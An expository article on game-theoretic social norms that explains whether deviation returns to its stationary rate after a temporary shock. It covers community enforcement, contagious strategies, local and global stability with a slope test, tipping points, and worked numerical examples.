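# Dynamic stability of social norms: whether deviation falls back to its usual rate after a temporary shock

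## What does it mean for a norm to recover from a shock?

In game theory, a social norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow, together with the sanctions they impose on anyone who breaks it. Economists usually model a norm as an equilibrium of a repeated game, in which no single person does better by breaking the rule as long as everyone else follows it. A norm is dynamically stable if, after some people break the rule by mistake or on purpose, the group's behaviour returns to what it was before. Some norms are equilibria but are not dynamically stable, and under such a norm a few mistakes can end cooperation in a community where nobody had a reason to cheat.

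Most of the theory concerns large groups whose members seldom deal with the same person twice. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) points out that buyers and sellers in online marketplaces often interact only once, and that bad ratings restrain dishonest sellers because later buyers will see them. Much of the formal work goes back to Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) and Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994).

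### The game

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Min, 2011), a set of lecture slides on Ellison's paper of the same name, describes a game with M players, where M is even and at least 4. The players are randomly paired in each period. Each player meets any given other player with probability 1/(M − 1), regardless of earlier pairings. The two players in a pair simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D).

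| Payoff to a player who... | if the partner plays C | if the partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| plays C | 1 | −l |
| plays D | 1 + g | 0 |

Here g is the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator, and l is the cooperator's loss when the partner defects. When both are positive, D gives a higher payoff than C whatever the partner does, so two people who met once and cared only about that meeting would both defect. Wolitzky also assumes g < 1 + l, so a pair's total payoff is higher when both cooperate than when only one does.

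Players discount the future by a factor δ between 0 and 1, so a payoff one period away counts for δ times as much as the same payoff now. Theorists multiply the discounted sum of payoffs by 1 − δ to put it on the scale of a single period's payoff. Cooperation forever is then worth 1, and mutual defection forever is worth 0.

A player's history is everything that player has seen so far. In the most basic version of the model, which Deb and González-Díaz (2019) also use, players see only what happened in their own past matches, and they don't know who their partners were. In other versions, players have more information. Kandori also studied communities in which each person carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) lets players see what their current partner did in earlier periods.

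A strategy specifies an action, or a probability of each action, after every history a player might see. A population strategy is a strategy that everyone follows. It covers histories that would never arise if everyone always obeyed the norm, which are the ones that matter after a shock.

### Why punishment has to come from strangers

Two people who face each other in every period can enforce cooperation themselves. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. A player who cheats gains g once but loses a payoff of 1 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, that loss is worth δ/(1 − δ) today, so a player does not gain by cheating if g ≤ δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently if δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

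Random matching breaks this arrangement. The victim of a defection will probably face somebody else next period and, under anonymity, could not recognise the offender anyway. Third parties therefore have to deter the offender, which is why economists call the mechanism community enforcement. Players who see only their own matches can use contagious strategies, in which a person who has met a defection defects against later partners, who then do the same. If players can see records, strangers can punish the offender specifically.

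Theorists then check whether any player would want to depart from the plan. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their own discounted payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. This requirement is weak because it allows threats that nobody would carry out if the occasion arose. Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the plan to be optimal for every player after every history, given beliefs consistent with small independent mistakes.

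The clause about beliefs affects whether the threat of punishment is credible. Suppose a player meets a defection in the first period. Because mistakes are independent, one is far more likely than M − 1 at once, so the player has to assume that almost everyone else is still cooperating. Wolitzky notes that a patient player in this position may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread of defection, in which case the threat is not credible. If the player could instead believe that the whole population had defected at once, defecting from then on would be the best reply.

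### The deviation rate and its stationary value

The deviation rate is the share of the population that plays D in a given period. A stationary value is a deviation rate that stays the same from one period to the next when everyone follows the norm and errors occur at their usual frequency. With finitely many players, next period's rate depends partly on who happens to be paired with whom. Many models therefore assume a continuum of players, a population so large that this randomness averages out.

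Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, I*, formally define a steady state for players who carry records. The state μ is the share of players who hold each possible record. Given a population strategy, an update map f turns this period's state into next period's, and a steady state is a state where f(μ) = μ. The state determines the deviation rate, because two partners' records determine how they play.

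A stripped-down case of their model shows how this works. Players are in good or bad standing. Two players in good standing cooperate with each other, and every other pair defects. Anyone who defects on a player in good standing while in good standing themselves falls into bad standing for life. In each period a share γ of the players survive, and newcomers in good standing replace the rest. Suppose nobody ever breaks the rules, but a clerical error moves a player from good to bad standing with probability ε. If B is the share in bad standing, then

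B(next period) = γ[B + ε(1 − B)],

and setting both sides equal gives B = γε/(1 − γ + γε). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, about 9% of players are in bad standing at any time. A match ends in cooperation only if both partners are in good standing, so the deviation rate is 1 − (1 − B)², or roughly 17%.

None of those defections is an offence, because the norm prescribes defection both for players in bad standing and for players in good standing who meet them. The deviation rate counts D whether it is a first offence or a prescribed punishment, and the two can look identical to the people involved. Dilmé (2014), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, studied anonymous players who take turns needing help, and there a person whom nobody helps cannot tell whether the partner is an offender or is passing on a punishment. Seeing a partner's past actions does not settle the matter either. Clark and colleagues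 observe that if records depend only on a player's own actions, any penalty for defecting on a cooperator must also fall on those who defect against a defector. Under a contagious strategy, a population in which everyone plays D may be obeying its norm perfectly, so a return to following the rules does not necessarily mean a return to cooperation.

A population strategy can also have more than one stationary value, as Clark and colleagues stress when discussing their existence theorem. Under the rule "do whatever your last partner did to you", each defection passes to exactly one other player, so without errors the number of defectors never changes and any starting deviation rate is stationary. Contagion without errors has at least two stationary values, 0 and 1. So even if we know that a norm has a cooperative stationary value, we still know little about whether the population will return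 to it from a different deviation rate.

### What counts as a temporary shock

A temporary shock is a one-time change in behaviour or in people's records that leaves the rules, payoffs and error rates unchanged. In the example with good and bad standing, a computer fault that puts a third of the players in bad standing overnight raises the deviation rate from 17% to about 56%. The excess in the share of players in bad standing is then multiplied by γ(1 − ε), about 0.989, each period, so half of it is gone after about 63 periods. Players in bad standing never regain good standing, so the excess disappears only because old players leave and newcomers arrive with clean records. With a fixed population (γ = 1) there would be no such recovery, because clerical errors would slowly push everybody into bad standing.

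The clerical errors are permanent noise. They recur in every period and are part of the reason the stationary value is 17% instead of zero. Min describes a similar device in Ellison's paper, where every player must play D with probability at least ε after every history. A lasting change in payoffs is different because it can stop the norm from being an equilibrium. For two fixed partners with δ = 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium when g = 1, since the threshold g/(1 + g) is then 0.5. If g rises to 3 and stays there, the threshold becomes 0.75 and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Returning to the old behaviour would then be against the players' interests, so their failure to return would not show that the norm was dynamically unstable under the old payoffs.

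In all of this the population strategy stays fixed. People change what they do because the strategy prescribes different actions after different histories, not because they are looking for a better strategy. Related research studies how people change strategies. Young uses stochastic evolutionary game theory to explain how norms about duelling, foot binding or retirement give way to other norms. Min summarises an example from Ellison's 1993 work in which players earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B and nothing if they differ. Everyone picks the best reply to what the population did last period, so a player chooses A whenever more than a third of potential partners did so. A large enough disturbance can then move the whole population from one convention to the other. Such models can explain why a norm gets replaced, but they are less informative about whether a norm with built-in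 punishments restores cooperation while people keep following it.

### Why equilibrium does not imply recovery

An equilibrium check concerns one person's choice. In *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), Heller and Mohlin start from a population that has followed a strategy for a long time and ask whether any one agent could gain by deviating. The dynamic question is where the population goes after deviations have happened. Even sequential equilibrium, which does cover the histories that follow a shock, requires only that each player's next move be optimal there, and defecting forever can meet that requirement.

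Takahashi's model is a compact example. Each player in a continuum population has a score V between 0 and 1, based on their past actions. Anyone who meets a partner with score V cooperates with probability V. Cooperating raises a player's own score by κl(1 − V), and defecting lowers it by κgV, where κ = (1 − δ)/δ. Takahashi chose these amounts so that the immediate gain from defecting exactly equals the discounted future loss from the lower score. Every player is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history, so nobody gains by departing from the strategy. This holds for any positive g and l, provided δ is at least g/(1 + g) and at least l/(1 + l). If everyone starts with a score of 1, everyone cooperates in every period.

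Now let some share of the players defect once by mistake, after which everybody returns to the same strategy. A player's action depends only on the partner's score, so averaging the two score changes over the population gives the path of the deviation rate d:

d(next period) = d − κ(l − g)d(1 − d).

Whether cooperation recovers depends on the sign of l − g. According to Celiktemur's *Micro Theory Reading Group* (2011), a set of slides on Takahashi's paper, cooperation returns to 100% if g < l, falls to zero if g > l, and stays wherever the shock left it if g = l. Suppose that δ = 0.9, g = 1, and the shock leaves 10% of the population defecting. If l = 1.5, the defection rate falls to 9.5% after one period and to 1% after about 42. If l = 0.5, it rises to 10.5% after one period and passes 90% after about 80. The outcomes differ even though individual incentives are the same in both cases,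 with everyone exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting at every history.

Replacing indifference with strict incentives does not guarantee that a norm will recover. Min describes a version of Ellison's construction without public randomization, a random draw that all players see and can use to switch behaviour at the same moment. This version is a sequential equilibrium in which the relevant incentives hold strictly, but the punishments never end, and payoffs do not return to the cooperative level after every finite history. Some authors therefore require recovery separately. *Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game with local interaction and local communication*, a paper on players who see only their neighbours' actions, looks for sequential equilibria that also satisfy "stability", meaning that cooperation resumes after any history.

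The implication also fails in the other direction. If everyone cooperated whatever had happened before, the deviation rate would drop back to zero one period after any shock. But that rule is not an equilibrium, since each player could gain an extra g from every defection without being punished. Dilmé explains that the two requirements conflict because defection has to persist in the population long enough for offenders to be affected by it, and if cooperation returns too quickly, they escape punishment.

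## How do local and global stability differ?

A norm may absorb a few defections and still collapse after many. To tell these cases apart, suppose that next period's deviation rate depends only on this period's:

x(t+1) = F(x(t)).

Here x(t) is the deviation rate in period t, a number between 0 and 1. F describes how the population as a whole responds when everyone follows the norm. A stationary value x* satisfies F(x*) = x*. A temporary shock moves the rate from x* to another value x(0) without changing F.

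Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used the same equation for riots. Each person in a crowd joins in once a large enough share of the others has, and F(x) is the share of people for whom x is large enough. Granovetter plotted F against the 45-degree line, where next period's rate equals this period's. The rate rises where the curve is above the line, falls where it is below, and is stationary where the two meet. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling found that a similar model could have several static equilibria, whereas Granovetter asked which one a crowd would reach if nobody was rioting at the start.

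### Staying near and coming back

Local stability has two requirements. First, the rate must stay within any chosen distance of x* if the shock is small enough: for every r > 0 there is an s > 0 such that, if |x(0) − x*| < s, then |x(t) − x*| < r for all t ≥ 0. Second, the rate must converge to x* after any small enough shock: there is an s > 0 such that, if |x(0) − x*| < s, then x(t) → x* as t → ∞.

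After a shock, the deviation rate can stay near x* without returning to it. If everyone copies their last partner, then F(x) = x, so a two-point shock lasts forever.

The deviation rate can also return to its usual level without staying near it after a small shock. Suppose everyone sees last period's deviation rate, defects if some but not all people defected, and cooperates otherwise. After a single defection, the rate jumps to 100%, then drops to zero one period later and stays there. The rate returns to zero within two periods of any shock, but even the smallest shock can make the whole population defect first.

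Local stability requires both properties in *Social Learning and the Shadow of the Past* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) and in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021).

Global stability in the strong sense means that x* is locally stable and that x(t) → x* for every x(0) from 0 to 1. This rules out any second stationary value, because a population that started there would remain there. Usage varies, however. Arigapudi and colleagues call a state globally stable if the population converges to it from every start in which both actions are in use, which leaves out 0% and 100%. *A Re-Interpretation of the Concept of Nash Equilibrium* (Carmona, 2003) restates Kandori's "global stability" as requiring only that continuation payoffs return to their original level from any state. The rule under which everybody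 defects once and then starts again would meet that requirement.

### The slope test

Let e(t) = x(t) − x* be the gap between the current rate and the stationary value. When the gap is small, F is close to its tangent line at x*, so

e(t+1) = F(x* + e(t)) − F(x*) ≈ F′(x*) e(t).

Each period multiplies the gap by roughly F′(x*). The gap therefore shrinks if |F′(x*)| < 1 and grows if |F′(x*)| > 1.

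To make this exact, assume that F has a continuous derivative and that |F′(x*)| < 1. Pick a number k between |F′(x*)| and 1. By continuity, |F′(x)| ≤ k throughout some interval of radius s around x*, and by the mean value theorem |F(x) − x*| ≤ k|x − x*| for every x in that interval. A rate that starts in the interval therefore never leaves it, and

|x(t) − x*| ≤ kᵗ |x(0) − x*|,

which goes to zero. That gives both halves of local stability. If |F′(x*)| > 1, the same argument with k > 1 shows that any small gap other than zero keeps growing until the rate has left the interval, so x* is not locally stable.

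In Takahashi's model with scores, the slope at zero deviation is 1 − κ(l − g), which is below 1 exactly when l > g. But full defection is also stationary in this model, so full cooperation is not globally stable in the strong sense even when l > g.

The slope also determines the speed of recovery. With a slope of 0.5 the gap halves every period, and with 0.99 it takes about 69 periods to halve. A negative slope makes the rate overshoot. *Threshold Models* (2009), a course chapter, gives an example in which people stay away from an event if they expect too few or too many others. Attendance has a stationary value of about 73%, where the slope is −1/2. Starting from 20%, attendance goes to 60%, 80%, 70%, 75% and 72.5%, alternating below and above the stationary value as it approaches it.

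When the slope is exactly 1 or −1, the test is inconclusive and the outcome depends on the curvature of F.

The test also covers only small shocks. For large ones, suppose F is continuous and never decreasing, meaning that more deviation today never leads to less tomorrow. *Threshold Models* contains the main step: if F(x) ≥ x, then F(F(x)) ≥ F(x), so a rate that has started to rise never falls later. Likewise, a rate that has started to fall never rises. A rate that moves in only one direction has to settle at a stationary value, so if there is only one such value, the population reaches it from any starting rate.

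If F can decrease, having only one stationary value does not guarantee global stability. For example, if everyone does the opposite of what their last partner did, F(x) = 1 − x and the only stationary value is 50%. But a population that starts at 30% alternates between 30% and 70% forever.

### Three illustrative rules

In each of the following rules, everyone in a very large population looks at what a few randomly chosen people did last period and then acts. The rules illustrate the dynamics and are not equilibria. They involve no payoffs, so nothing guarantees that people would want to follow them.

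| Rule | F(x) | Stationary values | Slopes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Deviate if either of two sampled people did | 1 − (1 − x)² | 0 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| (b) Deviate if both did; an error turns cooperation into deviation with probability ε | x² + ε(1 − x²) | ε/(1 − ε) and 1 | 2ε and 2(1 − ε) |
| (c) Copy the majority of three, with a 5% chance of doing the opposite | 0.05 + 0.9(3x² − 2x³) | 5.9%, 50% and 94.1% | 0.3, 1.35 and 0.3 |

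Under rule (a), a person cooperates only if both sampled people cooperated, which has probability (1 − x)². While deviation is rare, each deviator appears in about two other people's samples, so the deviation rate roughly doubles every period. After a shock of 1%, the rate passes 50% in the seventh period and 99% in the ninth. Full cooperation is a stationary value, but any shock, however small, ends it permanently.

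Arigapudi and colleagues found that universal defection can be unstable for a similar reason. In their model, people who reconsider their behaviour try each action k times against random partners and keep the one with the higher average payoff. Suppose almost everyone defects and a tiny share c cooperates. With probability about kc, a person meets one cooperator while trying cooperation and none while trying defection. Cooperation then earns [1 − (k − 1)l]/k on average and defection earns 0, so if k is at least 2 and l < 1/(k − 1), the person switches to cooperation and cooperators spread. If g is also below 1/(k − 1), the population converges to a state in which between 28% and 50% of people cooperate. With k = 1, gains and losses cancel to first order and cooperation slowly dies out. People in this model seek the action with the highest payoff, so their cooperation does not depend on the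 punishments that support a norm.

Rule (b) needs two deviations to produce another one. Assume that ε is below one half. To see where the rate goes from any start, subtract x from F(x) and factorise:

F(x) − x = (1 − ε)(x − 1)(x − ε/(1 − ε)).

This is positive below ε/(1 − ε) and negative between ε/(1 − ε) and 1. Since F is increasing, the rate moves towards ε/(1 − ε) without overshooting. With ε = 5%, the stationary value is 5.3%, and if a shock raises the rate to 90%, it then falls to 82%, 69%, 50%, 29%, 13% and 6.6% in successive periods. Recovery from nearly complete deviation starts slowly because the slope near 1 is almost 2, so the small gap below 100% nearly doubles each period. From 99%, the rate is still 78% after five periods, but it is below 6% after ten.

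The one exception is a start at exactly 100% deviation, where everyone samples two deviators and nobody ever cooperates. Rule (b) therefore falls just short of strong global stability. If errors also turned deviation into cooperation, even rarely, full deviation would no longer be stationary and the population would recover from every start.

Under rule (c), the chance that at least two of three sampled people deviated is 3x² − 2x³. The algebra is easier if we measure the rate from the midpoint, with u = x − 1/2:

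u(t+1) = 1.35u(t) − 1.8u(t)³.

The stationary values are u = 0 and u = ±√(0.35/1.8) = ±0.441, or deviation rates of 50%, 94.1% and 5.9%. The slope, 1.35 − 5.4u², is 1.35 at the middle value and 0.3 at the two outer values. Both outer values are locally stable because the slope there is below 1, and since there are two of them, neither is globally stable. The table shows two populations with a usual deviation rate of 5.9%, one shocked to 40% and the other to 60%.

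| Period | Shock to 40% | Shock to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| 2 | 32.4% | 67.6% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 15.6% | 84.4% |
| 6 | 10.9% | 89.1% |
| 8 | 6.6% | 93.4% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 94.0% |

A stationary value's basin of attraction is the set of starting rates from which a population converges to that value. For 5.9%, the basin is every rate below 50%. The unstable value at 50% is a tipping point because it separates this basin from the basin of 94.1%. Both populations follow the same rule with the same errors, and the shock lasted only one period in each, but the second population keeps deviating and would need another shock to return.

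More errors would remove the tipping point. If people do the opposite of the majority more than one time in six, the slope at 50% falls below 1, the two outer values disappear, and the population goes to 50% from any starting point. The 50% deviation rate is then globally stable, but it is far higher than the 5.9% the population could have kept with fewer errors.

Granovetter studied a related change by varying the standard deviation of thresholds in a crowd of 100 people, where thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. The number of rioters reaches only about six as long as the standard deviation is below roughly 12.2. Just above that point, it jumps to nearly 100 because the low stationary value and the tipping point merge and vanish. Raising the standard deviation is a lasting change in F, not a temporary shock.

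### How many actions people observe

Rules (a) and (b) use samples of two, and rule (c) uses samples of three. Heller and Mohlin asked how much depends on the sample size alone. In each period of their model, newcomers replace a share β of a very large population. Each newcomer observes some number of randomly chosen actions from the previous period (possibly none), picks an action in response and keeps it for life. The average number of actions that newcomers observe is m.

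If m is below 1, the starting point has no effect in the long run, whatever rule the newcomers follow. To see why, compare two populations that use the same rule but have different deviation rates, x and y. The share 1 − β who stay carry the old difference forward. Newcomers can behave differently only if they see different samples. A sample of n actions can differ only if at least one of the n does, and the probability of that is at most n|x − y|. Averaging over sample sizes gives

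|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ (1 − β + βm)|x − y|.

If m < 1, the factor in front is also below 1, so any two populations grow more alike every period. The population therefore has exactly one stationary value and converges to it from any starting point. The same is true when m equals 1, unless everyone observes exactly one action and can copy it.

When m exceeds 1, some rules have several stationary values. One such rule, which generalises rule (a), is to deviate after seeing at least one deviation. When deviation is rare, newcomers deviate at about m times the current rate, so the rate rises. Zero is therefore stationary but unstable, and after any shock the population converges to a second, higher stationary value.

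Whether a rule can have two *locally stable* values when m is between 1 and 2 depends on how the observations are distributed. If there are two actions and nobody observes more than two, F is at most a quadratic, so its graph crosses the 45-degree line at most twice. If it crosses twice, its slope exceeds 1 at one of the crossings, so at most one value is locally stable. With a few larger samples, two values can be locally stable. In one of Heller and Mohlin's examples, newcomers choose between two technologies, and 99% of them copy a single randomly chosen user. If the other 1% observe nobody and choose at random, m is 0.99 and the population always ends up split evenly. If that 1% instead follow the majority of three users, m is 1.02 and whichever technology starts with a majority takes over completely.

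When m is above 2, there is always a rule with two locally stable deviation rates. Under Heller and Mohlin's rule, newcomers deviate if they see at least two deviations, cooperate if they see none, and deviate with probability q, set slightly below 1/m, if they see exactly one. After a small shock, almost everyone who sees any deviation sees only one, so newcomers deviate at a rate of about qmx, which is less than the current rate x, and the shock fades. After a larger shock, more newcomers see two deviations. Because q is below one half, one newcomer who sees two deviations adds more to the deviation rate than two newcomers who see one each, and this can be enough to move the population to the second stable rate.

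In their prisoner's dilemma example, people look at their current partner's past actions, follow the majority, and defect with probability 51% if there is a tie. In 95% of matches they see two actions. If they see only one in the remaining 5%, F(x) = 1.019x − 0.019x². The slope at zero is above 1, so any amount of defection eventually spreads to everyone. If they instead see three actions in that 5%, F(x) = 0.969x + 0.131x² − 0.1x³, and full cooperation is locally stable, with a tipping point at 31% defection. Extra information in one match out of twenty thus protects cooperation against fairly large shocks, although recovery is slow because the slope at zero is still close to 1.

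For larger samples, Heller and Mohlin prove that some rules have several stationary or locally stable values, but many others behave differently. Rule (b), with a sample of two, has only one locally stable value. For small samples, the result guarantees that the population ends at the same value from every start, but that value may not be cooperation. For example, if half the newcomers observe nothing and deviate, the other half copy one observed action, and everyone is replaced each period, then F(x) = 0.5 + 0.5x and the population goes to 100% deviation from every start.

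Heller and Mohlin also sharpen the bound by weighting each sample size by how strongly people respond to what they see, which gives an effective sample size. For majority copying with samples of three and an error rate of ε, the effective sample size is 3(1 − 2ε), which is below 1 only if ε exceeds one third. But the population converges to the same state from every starting point once ε exceeds one sixth, so an effective sample size below 1 is sufficient for global stability but not necessary.

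### When the deviation rate is not the whole state

All of this assumes that today's deviation rate is enough to predict tomorrow's, which is often false when people keep records. In *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019), a record is good if it shows fewer than K defections, and two people cooperate only if both have good records. If K = 3, everyone cooperates in a population where nobody has a defection on record, and also in one where everybody has two, so the deviation rate is zero in both. Now suppose a clerical error adds one defection to a tenth of the records.

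In the first population nothing happens. In the second, a tenth of the players now have bad records, and 19% of actions are defections. Players with good records who defect against players with bad records receive a third mark. If B is the share of players with bad records, next period's share is B + B(1 − B) = 1 − (1 − B)², ignoring deaths and further errors. This is the equation for rule (a), and the deviation rate climbs from 19% to 34%, then 57%, then 81%.

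In an example from Clark and colleagues, everyone always takes the same action, so the deviation rate gives no information about which steady state the population is in. Records run from 0 to 2, and newcomers start at 0. A player with a record below 2 moves up one step with probability ε after meeting someone else below 2, and with certainty after meeting someone at 2. With a survival probability of 0.9 and ε = 0.001, there are three steady states, in which about 0.01%, 1.4% and 76% of players have a record of 2.

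Private memories raise the same problem. If players defect for two periods after meeting a defector, the deviation rate does not distinguish those who are about to stop from those who will defect for one more period. Private memories also limit what Heller and Mohlin's theorem implies for contagious strategies. A player who sees only the current partner's action observes one action per period but may react to a defection from long ago, and Heller and Mohlin's model does not include such memory.

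In these cases local and global stability must refer to the full state, such as the share of players with each record or memory. A norm can therefore fail to recover even if the deviation rate looks normal right after the shock. The definitions carry over once we choose a measure of distance between states. With finitely many records, a matrix of partial derivatives replaces the slope, and we test whether all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value.

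### Finite populations

In a finite population, F(x) is only the average of the possible deviation rates next period. Under rule (c) with 100 players, if the rate is 5.9% this period, next period's rate has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, so the rate never settles on a single number.

Chance matters most when few people have deviated. Under rule (a), a single deviator in a large population appears in two other people's samples on average, but has about a 14% chance of appearing in none. The deviation can also die out in later periods, which brings the total probability that it dies out to about 20%. So although any shock grows in a continuum of people, a shock of one deviator in a large finite population grows only about 80% of the time.

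Granovetter describes a similar effect in riots. Suppose thresholds in a city are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. In a crowd of 100 with exactly one person at each threshold, everyone would end up rioting, since each person who joins brings in the next. But if the crowd is a random sample from the city, about half the time it contains either nobody willing to start or one starter and nobody willing to follow, so at most one person riots.

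Convergence therefore has to be defined in terms of probabilities. One definition is that for every r > 0 and every p < 1 there is a time T such that, at any fixed t ≥ T, a large enough population is within r of x* with probability above p. Heller and Mohlin expect large finite populations to follow the continuum path closely over limited periods. If there is one globally stable value, the population will be near it almost all the time. If there are several locally stable values, the starting point will probably determine which one the population reaches first, but a rare run of chance events will eventually move it from one to another.

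Convergence of the expected deviation rate is a weaker property and can be misleading. Under rule (c), every player has at least a 5% chance of either action in every period, so a finite population can get from any state to any other. In the long run, the probability of being in each state no longer depends on where the population started. Because the rule treats cooperation and deviation symmetrically, the expected deviation rate converges to 50% from every starting point. But a large population spends most of its time around 5.9% or 94.1% and is seldom near 50%.

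## Why can a single defection end cooperation for good?

The best-known norm that fails to recover comes from *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, where Kandori proved that a community can sustain cooperation even if members know only what happened in their own matches. The players use a contagious strategy. Each player starts by cooperating and continues as long as both partners have cooperated in every match that player has had. After the first match in which either partner defects, both defect in every later match.

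If everyone follows this strategy without making a mistake, the deviation rate is zero. After one mistake, it rises to 100% and stays there. Most of the defectors are only reacting to someone else's defection.

### How fast defection spreads

Suppose k of the M players are defectors. Each of them meets a cooperator with probability (M − k)/(M − 1), and every such meeting turns one cooperator into a defector. Two defectors can't convert the same person in the same period, since each person has only one partner. The expected number of new defectors is therefore

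k(M − k)/(M − 1).

When k is small, the number of defectors nearly doubles each period. Later on, defectors increasingly meet one another and the growth slows, which gives the S-shaped curve known as logistic growth. With 100 players and one initial defection, the path looks roughly like this:

| Period | Defectors | New defectors created |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
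| 3 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 15.1 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 28.1 | 20.4 |
| 6 | 48.5 | 25.2 |
| 7 | 73.8 | 19.6 |
| 8 | 93.3 | 6.3 |
| 9 | 99.6 | 0.4 |

Each row applies the formula to the average in the row above. The true averages are slightly lower, because the number of new defectors is a concave function of k.

In a very large population, a deviation rate of x becomes x + x(1 − x) in the next period. This is the same equation as for rule (a) in the previous section, where people deviate if either of two sampled people did, so zero deviation is again stationary but unstable. The share of cooperators is squared every period, so the time to collapse grows only with the logarithm of the population. Starting from a single defector, more than half of a community of 100 is defecting after 7 periods, and more than half of a community of a million after about 20.

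Under rule (a), a lone deviation in a large finite population had about a 20% chance of dying out by luck. Under contagion, it can't die out, because defectors never go back to cooperating. Luck affects only how long the collapse takes.

In a group of four, the first defector is certain to meet a cooperator, so there are two defectors in the next period. From then on, the two defectors meet each other with probability 1/3 in each period, in which case nothing changes. With probability 2/3 they meet the two remaining cooperators, and all four players defect from the next period on. If T is the expected number of periods from two defectors to four, then T = 1 + T/3, so T = 1.5. The chance that anyone is still cooperating three periods after the second defector appears is (1/3)³, or about 4%.

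### Why nobody wants to start a contagion

An offender gains g at once and can go on exploiting cooperators for a while. But each cooperator a defector meets becomes a defector, so eventually there are none left to exploit. In *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, Camera and Gioffré (2014) therefore analyze the incentives by counting the cooperators a defector can expect to meet over a lifetime, discounting later meetings, and multiplying by the payoff from each.

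In the group of four, the offender meets one cooperator immediately. Once there are two defectors, the discounted number still to come is W = 2/3 + δW/3, which gives W = 2/(3 − δ). The total is 1 + δW = (3 + δ)/(3 − δ), and each of these meetings pays 1 + g. Cooperating forever pays 1/(1 − δ) in total, so a player has no reason to start a contagion if

(1 + g)(3 + δ)/(3 − δ) ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

With g = 1, this holds when δ is at least 0.69, whereas two fixed partners would need only 0.5. The threshold rises to about 0.89 for 100 players and about 0.965 for a million. Wolitzky stresses that this requirement is mild, since deterrence works whenever (1 − δ) log M is small enough. Still, for any fixed δ, the collapse comes too late to matter to the offender if the population is large enough. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, credit Kandori with showing that cooperation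 becomes harder to sustain as M grows and impossible in the limit.

The calculation also shows why the collapse has to last to deter defection. In the community of 100 with g = 1 and no discounting, the offender earns 2 from each cooperator and nothing from each defector, which averages more than 1 in each period through the sixth. After that the offender averages less than 1 per period, but until the end of period 11 their total is still higher than that of someone who always cooperated. If the whole community went back to cooperating before then, defecting would have been worthwhile, even for a perfectly patient player.

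The faster defection spreads, the more it deters players from defecting in the first place. Duffy and Xie studied 12 players with δ = 0.9 who meet in groups of varying size, where one defection makes everyone else in the group defect afterwards. With the payoff from full cooperation fixed at 1, they asked how large the extra payoff from defecting could be before someone would defect first. The limit is about 0.7 if the players meet in pairs and 0.9 if all 12 play together, in which case a single defection ends cooperation one period later. Similarly, Camera and Gioffré found that cooperation requires less patience if players can also see some actions outside their own match.

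Once everyone defects, no player can restore cooperation alone. A player who cooperates loses l without changing anyone's behaviour, because the partner will defect forever regardless. Even the effect of a very large favourable shock would not last. If 90% of a large, fully defecting population forgot the past and started cooperating again, the deviation rate would return to 97% within five periods.

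### Why people would pass it on

Deterrence also requires victims to retaliate, which is harder to arrange. An early victim knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating, and may prefer to slow the contagion by cooperating for one more period. That would avoid turning the next partner, whom the victim might exploit later, into a defector.

To see when this temptation is too weak to matter, compare the two kinds of partner the player might meet:

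- If the partner is a cooperator, playing C means giving up g now. In return, the player can expect to meet at most one extra cooperator later on, who is worth 1 + g. The net benefit is therefore at most 1.
- If the partner is a defector, playing C costs l and saves nobody.

With k defectors including the player, the first case has probability (M − k)/(M − 1) and the second has probability (k − 1)/(M − 1). So defecting is certainly the better choice if

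l ≥ (M − k)/(k − 1).

A large l helps because it increases the loss from cooperating with a defector. When the player is the first victim, k = 2 and the condition becomes l ≥ M − 2. Camera and Gioffré prove that this bound is sufficient for every discount factor and every belief about how many people are defecting. In a community of 100, the bound is 98. It falls to 10 if the player believes that ten people are already defecting, and to about 1 if the player believes that 50 are. Retaliation is therefore hardest to motivate at the beginning, when stopping the contagion would do the most good.

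The bound is often much higher than necessary. In the group of four, sparing a partner leaves three defectors where there would have been four, and gives the player a 1/3 chance of meeting the last cooperator in the next period. Weighing that against the costs gives the exact condition for the first victim:

l ≥ (2/3)δ(1 + g) − 2g.

With δ = 0.9 and g = 0.1, l must be at least 0.46. With g = 1, the right-hand side is negative, so any positive l is enough. A greater temptation to cheat makes people more willing to start a contagion, but also more willing to pass one on, because they gain more by defecting against a cooperator.

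The same trade-off appears in large groups. When two defectors are about to become four, sparing one partner leaves three. If the number of defectors doubles each period, this delays the collapse by log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 periods, so a very patient defector meets about 0.42 more cooperators. The defector then gains 0.42(1 + g) − g by sparing the partner, which is positive only if g is below about 0.7. For 100 very patient players with g = 0.1, l must be about 35, meaning that a player who cooperates with a defector must lose about 35 times what a player earns from mutual cooperation.

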